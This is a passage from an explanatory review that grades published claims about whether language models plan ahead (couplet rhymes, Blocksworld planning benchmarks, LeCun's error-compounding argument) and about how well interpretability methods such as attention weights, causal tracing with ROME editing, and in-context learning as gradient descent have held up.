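When the 14B model wrote "an", features for "accountant" were already active. Switching such features off made correct answers less likely, and multiplying them by five on the failed examples made "an" much more likely. Neither change did much when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default. Similar features also affected the choice of verb in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", which suggests the model isn't simply treating "an accountant" as one long word, since "is 1 dog" is not a word.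 Smaller models sometimes worked out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found this kind of planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. At the end of a question, they added a steering direction that shifted the answer from, for example, "eye" to "heart". All the models then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

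The two results are compatible. Steering adds a strong signal for the noun, and a model may respond to it even if its own signal is usually too weak. Hanna and Ameisen's 4B and 8B models responded in this way when they strengthened the planning features. When those models failed without steering, far fewer of these features were active.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In tests on couplets, Maar and colleagues steered each model at a single token, away from the first line's rhyme (such as "-ing") and towards another (such as "-ight"). Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Steering at the line break, where Lindsey's team had found Claude's plan, had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

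Steering the last word is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. A model that had not chosen a rhyme in advance could still use the sound stored at "wing" when it reached the end of its second line, so changing that sound would change its rhyme too. The result shows where the model stores the sound, but not whether it plans the rhyme.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions in Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, linear probes could predict the second rhyme from the line break, and the signal there grew stronger with model size. But in ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

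Then they tested whether the models used this information. They ran each model on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activation at the line break from one run into the other and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the first line of the run it was copied from. In Gemma 3 27B, the rate reached 63% at the best layer. It stayed close to zero in the largest Qwen and Llama models, although copying the activation for the first line's last word worked well in both.

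In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme depends on the last word of the line until around layer 30, and then on the line break. Five attention heads (separate units within the attention mechanism) carry most of the information from the word to the line break. Copying only what those five heads had picked up from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of samples. In the other models, the line break probably also picks up the sound of the word before it, but little that comes later depends on it. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that these models, too, hold a plan at the line break.

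The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of lines, with an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%. But Maar and colleagues also singled out Gemma 3 27B, using different lines and steering instead of patching, and Ma and Rui got the same result in a steering test. Neither study shows that the other models don't plan, since a plan could also be stored at the last word. Moving a sound to the line break is also not the same as choosing a word. Lindsey's team had gone further and found features for particular words there.

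### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Backward planning is harder to test, because almost any line can end in many ways. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the remaining line. If the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every" to lead up to "trick", it should supply an "-ick" word more often than it would for other lines. All the models supplied the expected rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, they supplied the new rhyme about as often as they supplied the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

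Hanna and Ameisen got a mostly negative result with Qwen-3. They steered each model towards a new rhyme and had it write a second line. They then removed the last word from this line and from the original second line, and had the model complete both while they continued to steer it. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But they were no more likely to do so after the new line than after the original, so they had apparently not written the new line to lead to that rhyme. The attribution graphs suggested that the models did little planning at first and, near the end of the second line, used the first line to find the sound they had to match.

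The results probably differ because the studies used different tests. Maar and colleagues compared each line with chance, so a few words near the end would be enough for a line to pass. "Bathed in golden", for example, makes "light" a likely ending whatever came before. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed both lines, which pushed it strongly towards the new rhyme and may have hidden a small effect of the wording.

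Other evidence suggests plans that cover a phrase but not a whole line. In a minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B had a feature for a word such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads usually affected word choice only towards the end of the line.

### Planning on one task, improvising on the next

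Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They looked for a feature that points to a specific later token. Suppressing it had to change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the output. When they gave Gemma 2 2B the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test, and the features that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the last step. This is the improvisation that Lindsey's team had expected to find in Claude.

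The same small model did plan on some programming tasks. To sort a list of pairs by their second element, it had to write a comma after the list's name and then an instruction containing the number 1. A feature for that 1 was active eleven tokens before the model wrote it. When the team suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. Of 60 tasks the model could solve, the team classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. It gave the other 36 neither label, partly because the test is inconclusive when the later token already appears in the prompt or when suppression produces gibberish.

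Nainani and colleagues also ran the version of the model without instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On one task it failed, it was planning toward two different tokens at once, and when the researchers suppressed the wrong one, it produced the right formula. They concluded that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

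Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", while Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning "is not universal". The first group means that every model they tested showed some sign of it, and the second that a model does not plan on every task. Both statements can be true. The findings on couplets differ mainly because the studies looked for different things:

| Study | Models | What counted as evidence | Result for couplets |
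|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features at the line break for a particular word, which change the line | Features for planned words in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | A feature that affects the next token, a later word and a token in between | Improvisation on the carrot couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | A rhyme sound that steering can change, and lines that point to it more often than chance | Some planning in all of them |
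| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | New lines that lead to a new rhyme better than the old lines do | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 70B | Activations at the line break that change the rhyme | Only Gemma 3 27B |

Larger models within a family usually show more planning, but size explains only some of the variation. Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and Llama 3.1 70B does not, and nobody has established what in their design or training accounts for this difference. The tools can also miss evidence of planning. Nainani and colleagues examined features in only one kind of component, so they could have missed a plan held elsewhere. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, which would have weakened the steering.

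### From one rhyme to a whole poem

These results undermine part of the Bubeck team's explanation for GPT-4's failures. A model that writes one token at a time can still represent a later word and use it to choose the words before it. Maar and colleagues also found signs of this ability, though weaker ones, in models without instruction tuning, so training on text prediction alone can produce it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the ability remains limited because text prediction barely penalizes a failure to plan. A model that wrongly chooses "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict the noun. Models that learn from the results of their own writing may face more pressure to plan.

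How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's activations reveal about its later output. The activations revealed mainly the next few tokens for text generated from a formal grammar, but they revealed a good deal about much later tokens for path-finding puzzles, where the right first step depends on the destination.

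None of these experiments tested anything as demanding as the poem that GPT-4 had to write. In the couplets, the model has to hold one word or sound for about eight tokens. The reversed poem needs a first line whose words also work in the opposite order, and no experiment has found a plan of that kind in a language model's activations. Bubeck's team may have been right that GPT-4 prepared very little, since nobody outside OpenAI can examine it to check. Their mistake was to treat its failures as proof that it had no wider view of its output.

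### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 fails at tasks in which the ending constrains the beginning (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) | Held | Its answers to the reversed poem and the sum show this. Later models' successes do not affect a claim about GPT-4. |
| It fails because it picks each word by a local and greedy process, with no global understanding (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) | Held in part | Planning in later models is mostly short and patchy, but models that write one token at a time can prepare for later words. Nobody has tested the claim inside GPT-4. |
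| One activation holds enough information to predict several tokens ahead accurately (Pal and colleagues, 2023) | Held in part | Predictions were more than twice as good as the baseline, but only about half were right, on favourable examples. The authors offered the claim as a conjecture. |
| Small language models do not prepare for later tokens to a significant extent (Wu and colleagues, 2024) | Held | Removing the reward for preparation barely hurt GPT-2. Later signs of planning come from larger models and mostly concern words that also affect the next token. |
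| Preparation for later tokens becomes more important as models grow (Wu and colleagues, 2024) | Held | The gap grew with size in Pythia, and later studies found the same trend for planning within several model families, using different definitions. |

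## Can language models plan a course of action?

A model that settles on "rabbit" before it writes the rest of the line has planned a word, but planning researchers use "planning" for something more demanding. They mean finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, when each action is possible only in some circumstances and changes what is possible afterwards. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has argued since 2022 that language models cannot do this on their own. Yann LeCun reached much the same conclusion from a different argument, that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer.

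### Blocks on a table

Planning researchers describe a situation as a set of facts, s. An action a has preconditions, which must all be in s before anyone can carry it out. It also has a list of facts that it makes true, add(a), and a list that it makes false, delete(a). Carrying it out produces the new situation

s′ = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a).

For example, a hand can put down a block only if it is holding that block. Afterwards the block is on the table and the hand is empty. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal is met at the end. A simple program can check this, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible.

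*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned such problems into a test for language models. Most of its results come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top. In one problem, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps: take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4 needlessly moved red to the table first, but its six-step plan was valid and counted as a success. On 600 problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34.3% and a version of GPT-3 did so for 6.8%.

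The team also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, with the same rules but misleading words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and "on top of" becomes "craves". The change makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the disguised problems when the prompt included a worked example, and one problem in 600 when it didn't. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that telling GPT-4 what the misleading words stood for raised its score only to 10%.

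### Kambhampati's case

In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati concluded that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". On this view, a model asked for a plan produces something resembling the plans in its training data, rather than searching through possible sequences of actions for one that works.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can't plan on their own. In their account, planning requires knowledge of what actions do and the ability to put actions in a sequence where no step spoils a later one. They accept that models have much of this knowledge. They think models' planning is overrated because users ask for things like wedding plans, which nobody executes line by line, so the clashes between steps never show. They also argue that because a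 model takes the same time on each token however hard the problem is, it "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

They also did not expect models to improve by criticising their own plans. Their evidence came from a puzzle in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched. GPT-4 was no better at judging colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

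Kambhampati's group therefore proposed a loop called LLM-Modulo. The model generates a plan, an outside program checks it and reports any faults, and the model tries again if there are any. Every plan that passes is valid if the checker has the right rules, but the model may never generate a plan that passes. The group reported 82% accuracy with this method on some of the Blocksworld problems.

One part of Kambhampati's case is hard to test. He wrote in the column that training a model on solved planning problems might raise its scores, but would only turn planning into retrieval. If success after training never counts as planning, high scores alone can't refute him. But he treated GPT-4's collapse on the disguised problems as evidence of retrieval, so a model that can solve them should count against his view.

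The collapse is also weaker evidence than it seems, because misleading words can cause a model that plans well to fail. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length. It solved 96% of their ordinary Blocksworld puzzles, but its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 versions that replaced the puzzles' usual words. It did worst when the replacement words suggested a different activity, such as planting and harvesting.

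### From o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of a version that used random strings as names. But when they made 100 problems impossible, o1-preview identified only 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. It was also expensive, at $42 per 100 problems. A conventional planner running on a personal computer solved all the solvable problems in about a quarter of a second each.

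Newer models have caught up with conventional planners on much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), later extended to models from 2026, tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from a planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a validation program checked every plan. In the disguised version of the tasks, random strings replaced all the names.

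| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

In four of the eight domains, Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random strings, which may have helped it. In the other four, it solved 141 tasks with ordinary names and 134 with disguised names, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

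The comparison with conventional planners is lopsided, though, because each planner had half an hour on one processor core, while the models ran on large clusters of graphics chips. Results also varied by domain. Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu at Blocksworld by 34 tasks to 29, but lost by 16 to 31 on tasks coordinating planetary rovers. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial puzzles, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 49.8% of the planning tasks. On the easy ones it scored 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people.

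### Has retrieval become reasoning?

Kambhampati's group changed how it described language models when o1 appeared. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that earlier models were roughly "approximate retrievers", but that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be an "approximate reasoner". Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam later preferred to call reasoning models "better generators", which guess correctly more often, in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025).

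They attribute the improvement to how developers train these models. A model produces many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They describe this as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". The process still uses the outside checker from their loop, but during training.

They also deny that the long written reasoning records a search. In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on mazes, each with a log of how a standard search program had solved it. For some of the networks, they paired each maze with the log from a different maze. These networks found paths as well as the others, or better. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that Kambhampati calls such written reasoning "mumblings".

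That is a good reason not to take Gemini's written account of its strategy at face value, but it doesn't explain how Gemini solves new problems with meaningless names. A small network trained only on mazes is also a poor guide to a model of Gemini's size. If "retrieval" covers the ability to solve such problems, the word is so broad that it is hard to think of a planning success it would exclude.

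The argument from computing time also fails to prove that language models can't plan. LeCun also made this argument, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that reasoning in language models is "very, very primitive" because they spend a constant amount of computation on each token. But a model can write more tokens when a problem is harder, and Gemini wrote many more for the disguised tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that length is an unreliable sign of effort. A network trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long logs for an open space with no walls. Even so, the extra tokens are available when a problem requires more computation.

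The strongest surviving part of Kambhampati's case is the practical point that a language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid unless an outside checker verifies it. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that adding a checker to o1 also improved its results.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun's argument applies to any long output, including a plan. Each time a model writes a token, there is some chance e that the token takes it out of the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is the same for every token, and no token can bring the model back, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

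P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e = 0.01 per token and the model cannot recover from an error, as in the case Dziri's team described, a 100-token answer is correct 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004% of the time. Better training only moves the problem to longer answers. Cutting e to 0.001 raises the 1,000-token figure to 37%, but a 10,000-token answer is still almost never correct.

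The algebra is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, asks whether the argument's assumptions describe real systems. LeCun himself said on the podcast that treating the errors as independent was "a very strong assumption". Suppose a model misreads one problem in 100 and gets every token of that answer wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate per token is 1%, yet 99% of its answers are correct, however long they are.

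Models can also recover from mistakes. In Blocksworld, a model can put a misplaced block back on the table, and a model that writes out its reasoning can correct a wrong line before it answers. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that writing intermediate steps can raise the chance of a correct answer, so the risk of error does not simply grow with each token.

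LeCun speaks of a set of reasonable answers, so a token counts as an error only if it rules out every good continuation. GPT-4's six-step plan, for example, departed from the shortest one at the third step and still reached the goal. Tokens that rule out every good continuation may be very rare, and estimating e by counting ordinary slips will give a figure that is far too high.

The results for o1-preview allow a rough check of the formula, applied to the steps of a plan. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the small problems, which need between 2 and 16 steps. Even if they all needed only 2, which would make the error rate per step as high as possible, a 40-step plan should succeed 0.978²⁰ = 64% of the time. On 110 larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. LeCun was right to worry about long problems, but a constant error rate does not explain this drop. The larger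 problems had up to 20 blocks, which probably made each step harder.

Other evidence is closer to what he predicted. In *SokoBench*, Monti et al. (2026) tested models on simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Performance fell consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Monti et al. suspect that the models made mistakes and could not recover from them. However, planning tools helped only modestly, so part of the problem may be counting squares and keeping track of positions.

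### How long a task can a model finish?

QwQ-32B wrote about 16,000 tokens, on average, for each puzzle in the first disguise that Kharlapenko's team tried. If 1% of its tokens had been errors and it could not recover from them, its chance of success would have been less than one in 10⁷⁰. It solved 35% of the puzzles. The formula would still fit that result if the error rate e were about one in 15,000, so a single success rate can't refute it. A better test is how accuracy changes with length, and the scores of DeepSeek's model rose as its reasoning grew longer.

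Corrêa and colleagues report several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729. At an error rate of 1% per step, a plan that long would succeed about once in 35 million attempts. The task was from a domain about lifts, where a planner can carry passengers one at a time and repeat the same few actions. The plan is therefore good evidence that a model can stay accurate over a long output, but weak evidence that it can carry out a difficult search.

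The formula fits even less well when a model works with a checker. Miranda points out that if a program such as Lean rejects a faulty step, the system can go back and try another, so a mistake need not ruin the final result. This also supports Kambhampati's advice to pair a model with a checker.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and chairs AMI Labs, a company that has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to language models, so he has a stake in the question. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as something that takes the state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. This definition is stricter than the one used in earlier sections, which a model can meet by tracking a situation without predicting how an action would change it. A system with such a world model could try out actions internally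 and choose a sequence that reaches its goal.

He says that "there's no search in a pure LLM". He accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search. He wants the search to happen in an abstract representation, not in words. His remarks don't settle how to classify a model like DeepSeek-R1, which can try one plan, abandon it and try another within a single chain of thought.

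LeCun added in April that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). PlanBench had tested this ability in its simplest form by giving GPT-4 a Blocksworld situation and a list of actions and asking for the result. GPT-4 was right 31.8% of the time. Models still have this weakness. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) found that most models scored below 65% on questions about actions and plans, and often could not identify which actions were possible in a given situation.

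But "almost none" is hard to reconcile with the plans that Corrêa's team validated, at least for worlds that a few rules describe. Whether the hand can lift a block depends on every earlier move, and one impossible action makes the whole plan invalid. A model can reduce how much it has to track, as Gemini often did by moving all the blocks to the table before building anything, but it still has to correctly predict the effects of its moves.

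V-JEPA 2, a system based on LeCun's approach, learned from over a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, according to a 2025 paper quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Researchers then used it to plan how robot arms in two laboratories would pick up and place objects, given a picture of the goal. This is evidence that a world model of LeCun's kind is useful for planning, but not that language models lack one.

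### Inside a model that plans

Kharlapenko's team looked for what changes inside QwQ-32B as it works on a disguised puzzle. They recorded the activations r(a, N) at the words for action a under disguise N, then calculated

v(a) = average over N of [r(a, N) − average over all actions of r(·, N)].

The subtraction removes what all the actions under one disguise have in common, and averaging over the disguises removes what is specific to one set of words. The result should represent what the action does.

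As the reasoning went on, the activations for the same action under different names became more alike. This similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model stopped examining single actions and began to chain them together. The team then took representations from late in successful attempts and added them to the early stages of new attempts. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%, so the model evidently used these representations. QwQ's base model, which lacks the extra training in reasoning, formed similar representations when it read QwQ's reasoning. The extra training may therefore have taught QwQ to write long enough to benefit from an ability it already had.

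This is causal evidence that a language model can work out what unfamiliar actions do and use the result. It doesn't show how QwQ chooses among sequences of actions, or whether it represents the goal separately from the current position of the blocks. If swapping one goal's representation for another's produced a valid plan for the new goal, that would be evidence of a separate goal. Representations of action sequences that the model considered and rejected would be evidence of search. Researchers have found signs of looking ahead in Leela, but Leela is a chess program trained to win, not a language model.

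A validated plan refutes the claim that a model cannot produce one, but it doesn't show whether the model searched for the plan. Kambhampati's and LeCun's claims about what models cannot do are therefore easier to grade than their claims about how models work internally.

### Grades

The table covers only claims made up to 2024, so it leaves out LeCun's later statements and Kambhampati's reading of reasoning models.

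| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and its contemporaries plan unreliably, and almost never succeed when the names are disguised (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) | Held | No model before o1 solved even 5% of the disguised Blocksworld problems. |
| Language models cannot plan by themselves (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) | Failed | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produce valid plans without tools. Kambhampati's group agrees that R1 generates tokens just as earlier models did. |
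| Models retrieve approximate plans and do not search (Kambhampati, 2023) | Held in part | It fits GPT-4's collapse, though misleading words can also hurt a capable planner. It fits poorly with later success on disguised tasks, and the mechanism remains unknown. |
| Models cannot check their own plans (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) | Held in part | GPT-4 judged solutions badly, and o1-preview missed most impossible problems. Later models can correct some of their mistakes. |
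| An outside checker makes a model's plans more reliable (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) | Held | It improved o1's results, and only a checker guarantees that a plan is valid. |
| The chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length (LeCun, 2024) | Failed | The formula needs independent errors and no recovery. Longer reasoning often improves answers, although performance does fall with length on some puzzles. LeCun called the independence assumption very strong. |
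| Language models cannot plan for situations unlike those in their training (LeCun, 2024) | Failed | Models solve newly generated tasks with meaningless names and about half of a new set of spatial puzzles, though less reliably than people. |

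## How did interpretability researchers' own claims fare?

Researchers who measure a model's activations have made mistakes about its workings, as have people who argue from its output. For example, they described Othello-GPT's representation of the board as essentially nonlinear. Researchers have since directly tested four of the best-known lines of interpretability work, on attention, factual memory, learning from examples, and the features that sparse autoencoders find.

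### Do attention weights explain an output?

A network with attention gives each word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. By 2019 researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map over the text and treated the most heavily weighted words as the reasons for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on networks of an older design, which read a text word by word in both directions. Such a network computes a list of numbers hₜ for each word, then combines the lists:

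ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ).

Here αₜ is the word's attention weight, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ turns the total into a probability.

If attention explains the output, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention with how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. On a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, the average agreement was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for online posts about hockey and baseball.

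Jain and Wallace found that changing a network's attention weights often left its output the same, which shouldn't happen if the weights explain the output. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but other weights that favoured "was" gave the same 1% probability that the review was positive. This can happen because the network mixes information between words before it applies attention. For example, if the score θ · hₜ is −4.6 for both words, the probability is about 1% however the network divides its attention between them. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations, and acknowledged in a footnote that one of them had earlier presented attention as an aid to interpretation.

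Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other measures convincing but objected to their invented attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so they had not shown that any single trained network would produce them. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, a network forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960 and one with ordinary attention scored 0.964, where 1 is perfect.

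Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, though the differences were less extreme. To find out whether the new weights were equally informative, they supplied them to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes in hospital notes | Film reviews | Single sentences from reviews |
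|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Attention trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On a fourth task, about anaemia, the altered weights did as well as the ordinary ones. Ordinary attention therefore usually carries information about which words matter, even though other weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the existence of these other weights should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation. Jain and Wallace revised their paper after an early version of the criticism appeared online.

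The debate mostly concerned networks with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, whereas a transformer has many. Later work on transformers supports a middle position. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, report that averaging attention across heads is unreliable. But with a learned weight for each head, attention identified influential words about as well as methods that repeatedly delete words and measure the effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased small language models' attention to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16% to 24%, but the models' use of context did not improve overall.

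### Does a fact have an address?

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran each prompt normally, then ran it again with noise added to the numbers representing its subject, such as "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one activation from the normal run, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. They called this method causal tracing.

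Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLP, the component of each layer that transforms each token's activation separately, contributed most at that position. The team proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt.

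To test the idea, they developed an editing method called ROME. It treats a table of weights W inside one MLP as a memory that returns a value when given a key. If k stands for the subject and v for the new answer, the edited table is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, and the use of C limits the damage to other memories.

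The edits worked well. GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the correct one in nearly every case, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. It still gave the correct answer a higher probability for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues took the results as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

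In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly to test whether edits work best where the tracing method locates a fact. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where this model is usually edited, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

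Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success and other editing methods, and in GPT-2 XL.

An edit can change a model's answer even if it is made somewhere other than where the model stores the fact. Suppose, as an invented example, that layer 5 adds 3 points to the score for "Seattle". An edit that adds 5 points to the score for "Paris" will change the answer whether researchers make it at layer 5 or layer 9, so its success shows only where they can override the fact. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, so the wide range of layers at which edits succeed doesn't contradict their whole account. But it does mean that a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact is stored at that layer.

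Hase and colleagues accepted that tracing had shown the last token of the subject's name to be important. That finding has held up. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same site in four models, including ones that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The exact layer varies much more. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three wordings the prompt used. *Moir* (2026) found that recall is concentrated in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B but spread much more broadly in OLMo 2.

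The edits are also shallower than the first results suggested. Meng and colleagues noted that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change the reverse statement of the fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in later tests, edits could be less reliable when people asked natural questions, let the model answer freely or made many edits in a row.

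David Bau, one of the original authors, later co-wrote *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of network. A footnote in that paper cites the finding by Hase's team that the best places to edit are not necessarily those that tracing identifies.

### Is learning from a prompt a form of training?

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although its weights don't change. In 2022 several groups proposed that the model does this by running a small training process inside its activations, using gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error.

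Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the number that goes with 3. A simple model predicts y = Wx and starts with W = 0. One step of gradient descent changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ,

where N is the number of examples and η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.2, W becomes 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, and the prediction for 3 is 3. An attention layer can get the same result without ever computing W. It multiplies the new x by each example's x, then uses the products to weight the examples' answers:

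0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3.

A second layer can take another step, which brings the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one attention layer can do this if it omits softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. They then trained such layers on invented problems of this kind, and the layers' predictions matched a step of gradient descent almost perfectly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that a single step is the best that one such layer can do under certain conditions. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2022) trained fuller transformers on similar problems. These behaved like one of several standard methods, including gradient descent, depending on their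 depth and the noise in the data.

From these results, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a general hypothesis about transformers trained to predict sequences. They expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", but the paper's title does not include this caution. Damai Dai and colleagues (2022) made the bolder claim that learning from a prompt amounts to implicit fine-tuning in real GPT models.

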